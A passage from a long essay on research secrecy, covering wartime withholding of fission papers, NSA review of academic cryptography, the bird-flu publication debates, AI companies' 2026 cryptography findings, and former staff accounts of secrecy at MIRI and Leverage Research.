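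Park and colleagues think this judgement was reasonable. With modern corrections, Bothe's graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite that the Americans eventually made for their reactor. Much of the difference came from the Americans' raw material, an unusually pure petroleum coke that a company in Pennsylvania happened to produce. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke as well.

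This is strong evidence that Bothe's error did not by itself prevent Germany from building a reactor, but Fermi's figure might still have been useful to the Germans. If they had read it in the summer of 1940, they would have had about 20 months to look for better graphite before the army's review, instead of the ten they had after Hanle's discovery. A manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, claimed after the war that the firm could have supplied a small amount of a purer kind in 1940.

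But publishing a result doesn't mean that the people who need it will notice. According to Ord, Soviet physicists correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published this in the Physical Review in 1940, but the countries that could have used it seem to have overlooked it. A paper by Fermi would probably have attracted more attention. It might also have helped Britain, where scientists wrongly dismissed graphite until the Americans corrected them.

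Withholding Turner's paper probably gained even less time. German physicists worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, within about two months of Turner's letter to Szilard.

Even a working reactor would have been only a first step towards a bomb. Ord puts the cost of the American bomb programme at $1.83 billion, with about 125,000 people working on it at its peak. By early 1942 Germany was short of steel, coal and oil and faced a long war. Its army would support nuclear research only if it was certain to be useful in the foreseeable future, and handed the programme to a civilian ministry. The German physicists also kept arranging their uranium in inefficient layers and didn't try the better lattice design until February 1945.

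In 2015 MIRI published a study by Grace of Szilard's efforts. According to MIRI's *New report*, the study concluded that these efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. *New report* adds that this may not have mattered much, because Germany ended up far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI had some reason to welcome a more impressive result, since it was interested in lessons for AI and adopted its own secrecy rule three years later. Later findings by Park and colleagues make the probable delay look smaller, at least for graphite.

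### What the missing papers revealed

The silence also alerted Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist, who noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that there was a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to start its own.

Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) gives the popular version of the story, in which Stalin promptly did so. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British bomb project, reviewed a history of the Soviet programme for *The New York Review of Books*. He thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet spies had also obtained a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet programme got a scientific director in October 1942, but did not become a crash programme until after Hiroshima.

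Flerov's letter shows that an expert can learn from silence, but it doesn't show that the silence led to Stalin getting the bomb. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided sending this signal. They could have kept publishing harmless papers under well-known names, but most of the people who might have written them were busy with the war.

Ord also thinks that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible, since governments hesitated to spend so much on something that might not work. The Americans could keep that secret only until they used one. An AI company gives away the equivalent secret whenever it releases a model with a new ability, even without explaining how the model works.

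### How AI research differs

Breit's committee had several advantages that AI researchers mostly lack.

In early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the key experiment, which required a powerful source of radioactivity and unusual skill. AI is similar in one respect, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. But someone can think of a better training method without owning any equipment. Szilard at first failed to persuade even the few physicists involved to withhold their papers, and in AI there are far more people to persuade.

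Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed the plan to withhold papers six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The physicists knew whom they wanted to keep their results from, and could still share them with colleagues in America and Britain. Alignment researchers can't decide whom to share with by country, because the laboratories that might misuse an insight are often the ones that need it.

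Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, so with editors' cooperation, Breit could control most of the field by writing a few letters. AI researchers can post papers online without asking an editor. Moderators of a forum such as LessWrong could hold back a worrying post, but its author could publish it elsewhere the same day.

The voluntary system operated for only a couple of years before the army took over, and the withheld papers appeared in print soon after the war. The secrecy lasted much longer, although Wellerstein told Grace that the people who set it up expected it to be temporary and that even military planners expected most of it to end shortly after the war. Szilard came to object to the army's rule against scientists discussing anything beyond their own tasks, and the general in charge had him watched, according to the Department of Energy's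 *Leo Szilard*.

MIRI's 2018 rule had no end date, and alignment researchers will have no event like the end of a war to mark when publishing has become safe. Like Breit, they could still promise to record the date of each withheld paper and publish the paper later with full credit, which would make secrecy less of a sacrifice for people early in their careers.

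## Voluntary review in cryptography and virology

Gregory Breit's committee asked physicists to withhold papers during a war, when most of them agreed on who the enemy was. Cryptographers and virologists later tried voluntary review in peacetime, when researchers had more reason to distrust the people asking them not to publish.

### The NSA and the Stanford cryptographers

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) controlled most American knowledge of cryptography, the science of codes. The agency deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper reads everything they send each other. Until then, people had to share a key before they could exchange coded messages.

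To use the method, two people publicly agree on two numbers, such as 23 and 5. The first secretly picks 7, divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. The second secretly picks 3, divides 5³ by 23 and sends the remainder, 10. The first then computes the remainder of 10⁷ and the second the remainder of 17³. Both get 14, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper would have to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 17 or 10. That is easy with numbers this small, but nobody had published a practical way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

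According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen any secret documents but still considered their technique classified. In July 1977, Joseph Meyer warned the engineering society that published Hellman's papers that it and its authors might be breaking arms-export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress academic work and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

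Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which topics to leave alone, but its staff wouldn't tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and told Hellman that the university would defend him in court, but that he would have to serve any jail sentence himself. A professor could survive a long court case more easily than a student could, so that October Hellman presented papers by two of his students at a symposium while they stood on stage, and none of the three was prosecuted.

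Inventors had less protection. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order instead. If he disclosed how the device worked, he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Patent Office didn't justify the order, say how long it would last, or mention any way to appeal. After protests in the press, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

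### Inman's letters and the review of 1980

Inman first tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but the bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA's internal history. The agency could also influence grants, because the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American academic research, had agreed in 1977 to send it cryptography proposals for comment. The foundation would ignore any objection that came without reasons.

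In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, a widely used form of public-key cryptography. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that they ask the NSA for money instead. Adleman feared that his work would end up classified. The NSF funded both proposals anyway, but first asked Adleman to let it review any results that might need classifying, and to delay publication for up to 60 days during the review. MIT, where Rivest worked, thought the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts, and it negotiated different wording.

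The NSA had reviewed and approved an earlier funding proposal of Rivest's, and he used the money to develop RSA. According to the agency's history, the proposal was "so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Reviewers who see only a plan will often miss such threats, since the researchers themselves may not know what they will find.

At the NSA's request, a group of nine people then looked for a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt they couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. They recommended a voluntary trial with these rules:

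- The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they sent them to a journal.
- It would return them promptly and explain any changes or delays it wanted, as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Neither authors nor journals had to take part or do what the NSA asked.

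Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge of real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could be a first step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and in both cases it reached an agreement with the authors. This was a light burden, but the figures cover only papers submitted voluntarily. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might be published, and that the risk would grow as more people entered the field. Cryptography was then unusually easy to supervise because it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year.

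Accounts differ on what happened to the review. Inman recalled in 2014 that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. But the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the procedure as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent lasting damage to academic research. Both could be true if the procedure formally remained in place after researchers stopped using it.

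### What the NSA's fears came to

The papers that alarmed the NSA most appeared in 1976 and 1977, before the review began, so the review can't explain why they did so little damage. Inman said people adopted the new methods much more slowly than he had expected, and foreign governments encrypted less of their traffic than the agency had projected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he recalled. He has no obvious reason to play down a danger he spent years warning about, so his account is fairly convincing. He also said that, looking back, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could make encryption available to protect companies' information.

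But the NSA also limited the damage in other ways, by influencing research grants and national standards, including the Data Encryption Standard that banks and businesses used. Declassified documents show that the agency wanted IBM, which designed the standard, to cut the secret key from 64 bits to 48, and that they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so an attacker had to try only 1/256 as many keys as with 64 bits.

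In 1979 Inman publicly called the accusation that the NSA had weakened the standard "totally false". Judging by the documents, his denial was misleading at best. According to the National Research Council, the agency also seems to have strengthened the standard against a kind of attack that few outsiders then knew about. Outsiders at the time couldn't tell which changes helped them and which helped the NSA.

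### The secret British invention

James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson developed public-key cryptography at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, before Diffie and Hellman discovered it. Their work included an equivalent of RSA and the method that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ called it "non-secret encryption" and kept it secret until 1997.

GCHQ's head start was about three years. In July 1976 Ellis read an early paper by Diffie and Hellman and judged that they had little idea how to make the concept practical. Diffie and Hellman worked it out a month later, according to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*. For the next 21 years, GCHQ was hiding only the fact that it had made the discovery first.

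Diffie visited Ellis in 1982, hoping to learn how he had come to invent public-key cryptography. Ellis denied even being a cryptographer, so two of the people who had thought hardest about the subject could not discuss it. Ellis died in November 1997, a month before GCHQ made his work public.

The public lost little from the first three years of secrecy, because few people outside governments yet needed encryption. It would have lost far more if nobody at Stanford had come up with the same idea, since the technique now protects billions of banking and shopping transactions. If any of MIRI's withheld research is useful, the public could likewise lose its benefits unless someone else makes the same discoveries.

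### The journal editors' statement of 2003

Virologists came under similar pressure after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Two papers added to the worry. Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile had added a gene to mousepox, and the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. A team in New York then built poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using its published genetic sequence.

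In February 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals published a joint statement insisting that papers contain enough detail for other scientists to reproduce the work. But they accepted that the potential harm of publishing a paper would occasionally outweigh the benefit, and that the journal should then ask for changes or reject it.

The statement left the decision to each editor and gave no test for making it. Editors were a sensible choice in some ways, because they know their subjects and already read every submission. But they also like to publish striking papers, and few are experts on weapons. An author rejected by one journal could also try another, as the researchers who synthesized horsepox later did.

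### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The hardest test of the new approach involved H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each submitted a paper describing a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier had altered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka had combined one of its genes with the virus behind the 2009 pandemic.

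The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board advised *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce this advice, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government created a way to send the missing details to scientists who needed them. In January leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which ended up lasting about a year.

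Redaction required somebody to decide who could see the full papers, and officials didn't find a workable way to do it. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured full publication after a delay. In late March the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The revised text made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died of Fouchier's virus, and board members thought that knowing the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June 2012.

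A board should be willing to change its mind after seeing better information, but Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against releasing Fouchier's paper, complained that the organizers had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did. The National Institutes of Health ran the board and had also paid for both studies, so its officials would have found it awkward if the board had concluded that the work was too dangerous to publish.

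The review also came very late. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so other virologists already knew such results were possible. Afterwards, American officials paid more attention to experiments before they began, and from 2014 to 2017 the government suspended new funding for some work of this kind.

No outbreak or attack is publicly known to have come from either paper. That is reassuring, but it is not very strong evidence that publication was safe. If the papers had created a 1% chance of disaster each year, the chance of going 14 years without one would still be 87%.

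### Anthropic's lattice results

AI companies faced the same questions in 2026, when their models began finding weaknesses in cryptography. On 16 November, Anthropic privately sent several outside cryptographers new results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers are based on lattices. Anthropic published the results two weeks later. On the same day, the cryptographers released their own review, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

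Anthropic's main result was a quantum attack on lattices built from blocks with a repeating structure. For a fixed number of blocks of size *n*, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*. This is much slower than exponential growth, so making the blocks bigger would add far less security than cryptographers had thought.

The American standards, however, keep *n* at 256 and add blocks to increase security. At those sizes the attack is much less effective than previously known attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer would be far too few to break the weakest version. The reviewers expected somebody to improve the attack, but advised people to keep adopting the new standards because a quantum computer could break the old systems far more easily.

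This review came close to the outside check that critics of secrecy want. The reviewers explained their reasoning in public, so other cryptographers could dispute it. They also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. But Anthropic chose whom to tell first, and the case was easy because the attack was too slow for anyone to use.

### The discoveries nobody published

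On 2 December, the NSA and two other American agencies issued a more serious warning, announcing that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

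The agencies didn't name the systems, and many people assumed the warning was about Anthropic's paper. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse had learned of the discovery through classified channels and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

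In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

There is a good case for withholding these details. Users don't need them to protect themselves, because they can switch to the new standards, which don't share the weaknesses. The details will also become much less dangerous once most systems have switched, so the secrecy can eventually end. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027, and Britain's deadline for the highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. However, spies who have stored old encrypted messages might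 still be able to read them after the switch.

The main doubt is whether the secret will last that long. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, so a third might too, and anyone who read the announcement knows there are weaknesses to find. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer whom the companies cite, argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

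The shortage of facts encouraged people to imagine the worst. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online rumours that RSA was completely broken and that banks would be vulnerable within days. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings also rattled financial markets. Officials could have said on the first day that the discovery was unrelated to the lattice paper while revealing very little, and this might have prevented some of the alarm.

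The NSA may now get more control than it had in 1980. Reuters reported on 6 December that the agency was considering security clearances for AI industry researchers doing sensitive code-breaking work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look at significant findings. Faisal (2026) relates in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* that, according to Reuters' sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic as early as October. The pauses were voluntary, but companies that fear regulation have a strong reason to agree. Davida had warned that voluntary review could lead to this kind of compulsion.

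### Who judged, and what they stood to gain

| Case | Who judged the hazard | The judge's own interest | Whether the feared harm came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic cryptography, 1975–1982 | The NSA, later with an appeal committee | Reading foreign governments' messages | Much less than the NSA expected |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | GCHQ | The same | Others published the idea, with no clear disaster |
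| Bird flu papers | A board of outside experts, then two journals | The agency running the board had funded the studies, and journals want important papers | None publicly known |
| Anthropic's lattice results | Anthropic, with outside cryptographers | Anthropic gains prestige from the discovery | None so far, and none likely without a much faster attack |
| Unpublished weaknesses of 2026 | The NSA and two AI companies | The NSA breaks codes, and the companies want to continue their research | Too early to tell |

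Each of these judges had some stake in the outcome, but a stake doesn't always decide it. The NSA might have preferred to exploit the 2026 weaknesses quietly. It gave up some of that advantage by urging everyone to replace the affected systems, since foreign governments can read its advice too.

Researchers also have a personal interest in publishing. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Corrigan-Gibbs that anyone with a breakthrough will want to tell people about it. Hellman admitted that during his dispute with the NSA he had listened to his ego and told himself to "forget about what's right". He later recognized his own reasoning in a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they had kept working on the bomb after Germany's defeat. He still thought he would have done most of the same things, but he had been lucky that his invention was less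 dangerous than theirs.

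## Whether secrecy silenced or harmed people inside

Reviewers could delay cryptography and bird flu papers, but scientists could still discuss their work with colleagues and complain openly about the reviewers. Staff at a secretive organization may be unable to do either. In October 2021, former insider Zoe Curzi described what this was like at Leverage Research, and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, followed with *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021).

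### Taylor's account of MIRI

Taylor chose MIRI over a job offer from Google and enjoyed the work, at least at first. By her account, the atmosphere changed around 2017, when the leaders of MIRI and CFAR came to expect AGI much sooner. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to admit having one. Instead, they were supposed to describe their work to an executive, who would put people with similar projects in touch.

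This was stricter than the policy MIRI announced in November 2018, which let colleagues share insights with one another. Taylor left 17 months before that announcement, so she witnessed an earlier, less formal stage of MIRI's secrecy.

Taylor also wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. Others discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about it among rationalists would make AI come sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invited readers to judge for themselves how dangerous the forecasts were. A forecast doesn't explain how to build anything, so it could have been at most an attention hazard.

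Some of the pressure was about what to believe. People told Taylor that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted AGI was close, she must think she was better at reasoning than Yudkowsky. (She later added that Yudkowsky himself would reject this way of arguing.)

Taylor had a psychotic break in the autumn of 2017, three to four months after leaving MIRI, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believed she could destroy everything "through subtle mental movements". She asked whether this was surprising after people had encouraged her for more than a year to think that a blog post about AI forecasting might destroy the world.

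She didn't want readers to conclude that MIRI was a cult. She thought the label made Leverage and MIRI sound much worse than a normal company could be, and that normal companies often damage their employees' mental health too. To her, the specifics mattered more than the category. She also wasn't sad to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia. Her second post, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), was angrier. She called discouraging contact with critics "a common cult tactic", but still blamed the situation more than the individuals.

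### Curzi's account of Leverage

Curzi published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on 13 October 2021, according to EA Forum. As Taylor summarizes it, people leaving Leverage signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organization and usually talked about what had happened there only in secret. Curzi was also afraid of how people would respond. She wrote that Leverage had been "very good at convincing me that I was wrong", and that it took her years to trust herself again.

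Leverage's exit agreement protected the organization's reputation, much as OpenAI's exit agreements later did for that company. It had little to do with dangerous knowledge, and it withheld information that a prospective recruit or donor would want.

Leverage does not seem to have asked everyone to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A person who spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 said in a reply to *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021) that much of Curzi's account was true and the rest fitted what they had seen, but that they had not come across such an agreement. Another commenter, though only a client, recalled Leverage asking for one at a first session of its psychological coaching.

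Leaders meanwhile learned a great deal about the people below them. Curzi described trainers doing "vulnerable, deep psychological work" with people they lived with or made funding decisions about, but never with their own superiors. The agreement therefore limited what people could say about leaders who might know their most private thoughts.

People who had signed nothing also kept quiet. The 2014 visitor had criticized Leverage anonymously for years to avoid trouble with friends who were more involved. After commenting openly for the first time, the visitor received an email saying that Leverage's founder had guessed who wrote an anonymous post from 2018.

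Politeness can also delay criticism. Before publishing *Research Deprioritizing External Communication* (Kaufman, 2022), Jeff Kaufman showed Leverage a draft. Leverage pointed out some errors, which Kaufman fixed, but the emails grew to more than 10,000 words over three weeks, and Kaufman ran out of time and motivation. Kaufman published the post only after coming across the draft again.

Outsiders knew much less about Leverage Research than people with the right friends. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* reports that its writer kept meeting people who were unaware of basic facts about the organization. Anyone who had spent time around Leverage knew these facts, but nobody had published them in one place.

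### Whether MIRI was like Leverage

Taylor thought that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR. Several commenters disagreed. One had spent the previous few days talking to many people about Leverage and found its secrecy and paranoia about leaks "drastically higher than anywhere else in the community". This commenter also disliked MIRI's secrecy and thought its leaders had underestimated the downsides, but had never heard of MIRI or CFAR isolating people from their friends or threatening them to prevent criticism of the organization.

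The 2014 visitor rated several organizations by how much they could distort a person's sense of reality. Leverage scored about nine, and the others, including MIRI and CFAR, scored seven or lower. A seven would still be some cause for concern, though the visitor didn't define the scale.

The commenter who made the strongest comparison asked readers not to take it at face value. Confidentiality agreements and worry about causing legal trouble for other people kept the commenter from giving concrete examples. If that is right, an organization's secrecy becomes harder to prove as it gets worse.

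Taylor thought people at Leverage could discuss strange ideas about how minds influence each other more openly than people around MIRI and CFAR, who discussed them covertly and called each other crazy for taking them seriously. She thought this left the people most worried by such ideas with less support.

Much of a pseudonymous account of life at CFAR was unfamiliar to another former employee, who had run its main workshops. The pseudonymous writer said that the longer people stayed, the less they felt friends and family outside could understand them, but the former employee's friendships outside the community had grown stronger. Nobody had asked the former employee to sign a nondisclosure agreement either, or suggested they not speak freely. The former employee still found other parts of the account believable, and acknowledged having been in a fairly secure job.

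Someone then pointed out that people may behave better in front of a colleague who is likely to object. The former employee agreed, and said this had already happened with someone else in the community, who misbehaved in front of others but rarely in front of the former employee. Witnesses assumed the former employee already knew about the misconduct, so they didn't mention it. A colleague can therefore honestly report seeing no misconduct even when there was some.

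Other commenters thought the rule against asking about projects sounded normal. One said that people who do classified work for the government often can't discuss a project even with others in the same small group. Taylor replied that MIRI's rule concealed only who had a secret project, and that knowing this would hardly help anyone build AGI. Researchers could have said they had a secret project without saying what it was. Conjecture later let its staff tell colleagues roughly that much.

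Taylor's objection is good, and the comparison with classified work is not entirely comforting even without it. A commenter who had done classified work for an American company had the impression that employees were supposed to report mental health problems immediately to the security office, which would then tell the military, which might revoke their clearance. An employee who was becoming ill would therefore have had a strong reason to hide it.

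### What Soares confirmed and disputed

Soares, who had been Taylor's boss, replied that she was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them". But he thought she had misconstrued some of their conversations, and he remembered frequent miscommunication between them before she left. He had hesitated to reply because other people might be less willing to criticize a former employer if they expected the employer to argue with them.

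Soares and Taylor remembered the rule about secret projects differently. Soares recalled that some researchers wanted to work in private, and that a long discussion followed about what this covered, including whether a project could keep its list of participants secret. He wanted everyone to get back to research, and told them something like "come to me if you're having trouble". Taylor remembered hearing the rule announced from above at a meeting. She had complained about it, and thought MIRI might have changed it afterwards. Another commenter had the impression that many researchers liked strict silence because it was simpler than working out what they were allowed to say.

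These memories conflict less than they seem to. A junior researcher may well take a boss's offer to handle awkward questions as an instruction to stop asking them. Both sides agree that MIRI kept some projects private from its own staff, and that Soares offered to deal with difficulties this caused. They disagree about who wanted the arrangement and whether it was compulsory, and nobody has published a written version of the rule that could settle the dispute.

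Their other main disagreement was about a conversation on how close AGI was. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor wrote that Soares told her the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available. He encouraged her to work out how they fitted together but gave her no hints, because hints would be dangerous. She took this to mean that MIRI already knew of a working design, and concluded that she was supposed to pretend to have dangerous knowledge to join an inner circle.

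Soares said he had meant something much weaker. Taylor had argued that AGI was far off, and he had replied in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in the literature. He didn't think this was likely and didn't expect either of them to produce a working design. Taylor added his correction to her post but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

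Misunderstandings like this happen in any office, but secrecy makes them harder to clear up. A researcher who thinks the boss is hiding a design for AGI can't easily ask colleagues whether they think so too if she isn't supposed to ask about their work. Taylor admitted she could have asked Soares more questions, but said the stress of the situation made it hard to ask.

### What made Taylor ill

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and prominent rationalist blogger, commented on Taylor's first post that she had not mentioned belonging to a circle around a former head of MIRI who had become one of its critics. Alexander thought the circle encouraged people to distrust MIRI and take psychedelic drugs, and that this explained her illness better than anything MIRI had done. He acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for some of his claims. He later added that the former head disputed his account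 and that they were still trying to establish the details.

Readers seem to have found Alexander persuasive. Taylor noted that her post had more than 200 points before he commented. By the time she wrote *Occupational Infohazards* two months later, the post had fallen to 61 points and his comment had 382.

Taylor replied that before she talked much with the former head, she had already been taking psychedelics and felt that people around her were acting harmfully. She found it a relief to talk to him about this. She said he had influenced her and that a medication he suggested for her insomnia turned out to worsen her psychosis, but she considered him a minor cause of it. Friends who consulted him had tried to look after her at home for a week before deciding to send her to hospital.

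Taylor listed many other influences. She had taken a psychedelic and then gone three nights without sleep. She had been reading about evil and hell, including in a novel by Alexander. Her job also involved thinking seriously about scenarios in which an AI tortures enormous numbers of people. MIRI considered these scenarios unlikely but bad enough to matter.

She thought the main problem was that she had encountered frightening ideas and usually couldn't talk about them. She compared this to the stress of being a spy whose secrets could put other people at risk. The secrecy also made her wonder whether her own motives were bad, since withholding information from colleagues makes more sense if their motives are bad. She couldn't check whether the secrecy was necessary because the evidence for it was also secret. Critics of secretive groups in general complain about the same problem.

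The best example Taylor could remember of MIRI's leaders looking after her was that they referred her to Anna Salamon for advice on coping psychologically with keeping secrets. Taylor didn't trust Salamon enough to follow this up, and thought the suggestion amounted to telling her "to learn to shut up better". Conjecture's later idea of letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret would have been more useful to someone in her position.

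Neither Taylor nor Alexander was a neutral judge of the cause. Taylor wanted to protect a friend from blame, and admitted that this had probably made her write "in a more lawyer-y fashion". Alexander called himself "obviously biased" as a psychiatrist, and based part of his account on what he inferred from hers.

They could both be partly right. Someone who can't discuss her worries at work will take them to whoever will listen. Taylor said that in 2017 the former head of MIRI gave her more helpful information than anyone else. If he influenced her badly, MIRI's secrecy may have increased his influence. The secrecy plausibly contributed to her illness, but the evidence doesn't show that it was the main cause, and nobody can know whether she would have stayed well at a more open organization.

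### How much a few witnesses can show

Taylor, a former MIRI employee, is a good witness to what people there told her about its restrictions and how that felt. Her explanation of why MIRI imposed them is less reliable, and her account of whether they caused her illness is less reliable still, because the illness affected her judgement.

Even if the diagnosis were certain, it would be weak evidence about the effects of the secrecy norm. Suppose that an organization has 30 staff, and that without secrecy each has a 3% chance of a serious breakdown over several years. The chance of at least one breakdown is then 60%. If secrecy doubles each person's risk to 6%, the chance is 84%. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that secrecy doubled the risk or had no effect should raise the probability of doubling to only about 58% after learning of at least one breakdown. These numbers are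 invented, but one case is always weak evidence about a rate. Taylor's description of how secrecy affected her thinking adds some evidence, because a breakdown from unrelated causes would be less likely to revolve around hidden knowledge and cover-ups. But people often build delusions out of whatever is around them, so her description adds less than it might seem to.

The number of people who speak out is also a poor guide to how many were harmed. If an open organization harms ten people and half of them write about it, while a secretive one harms 20 and a tenth of them do, the public will read five complaints about the first and two about the second. The commenter who found Leverage more secretive thought something like this had happened, with far more people hurt there than had spoken out. But people who were content have little reason to publish a long essay about it.

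The evidence that people stayed silent is much stronger than the evidence that secrecy made anyone ill. Taylor waited four years to write about MIRI, largely because she was afraid, and wrote only after seeing that LessWrong had received Curzi's post well. The 2014 visitor and the commenter with confidentiality agreements, who were both much more critical of Leverage than of MIRI, had also held back what they knew. But secrecy was not necessarily the only source of Taylor's fear. She said nobody at MIRI pressured her to sign a nondisclosure agreement, and she later judged some of her fears unrealistic.

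Later, a participant in a discussion of *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), about a project that began in 2022, had heard a few people say that MIRI's confidentiality norms had harmed them in various ways. This is hearsay without details of the harm, but it suggests that Taylor was not the only one. The same participant thought it reasonable for MIRI's leaders to work closely only with people who agreed to confidentiality, since anyone who didn't think that was worthwhile could decline.

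That defence works better for people who joined in 2022 than for Taylor. By 2022 MIRI had been publicly committed to secrecy for nearly four years, so an applicant could ask about it and turn down the job. Taylor had joined in 2015, before the restrictions tightened. She could object or resign, but resigning would have meant giving up work she believed might help save the world.

Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Someone independent could interview everyone who had worked under a secrecy rule, including those with no complaints, and compare them with people who did similar work in the open. The organization would first have to release interviewees from any agreement not to criticize it. Leverage published its own *Experiences Inquiry Report* in April 2022, but former members may be less frank with an organization they fear than with an outsider.

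## What secrecy costs in outside criticism and corrected errors

Secrecy can also damage the research itself, even when an organization's staff are well and can complain freely. People who work in private lose most of the readers who might have noticed their mistakes.

### How an error survives

Suppose a researcher has a promising idea for making AI systems easier to understand, but it depends on a false assumption. If the researcher publishes the idea, a reader may question the assumption, recognize the idea from an older paper, or try to build on it and find that it doesn't work. If the researcher keeps it private, only colleagues can object, and they may have joined the organization because they share the assumption. A specialist elsewhere who tried the same thing five years ago will never hear about it. When the project fails, nobody outside the organization learns that it did. If four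 other groups later have the same idea and each spends six months on it, they waste a combined two years of work.

An error can survive even when someone nearby has the correction, as Walther Bothe's mistake about graphite apparently did.

People can also forget what they have withheld, and it then stays secret unless someone makes the effort to publish it. MIRI reportedly spent almost six months deciding whether to publish logical induction, and then did. But someone who followed MIRI closely knew of something it had decided not to publish in 2010, and suspected eight years later that MIRI had forgotten about it.

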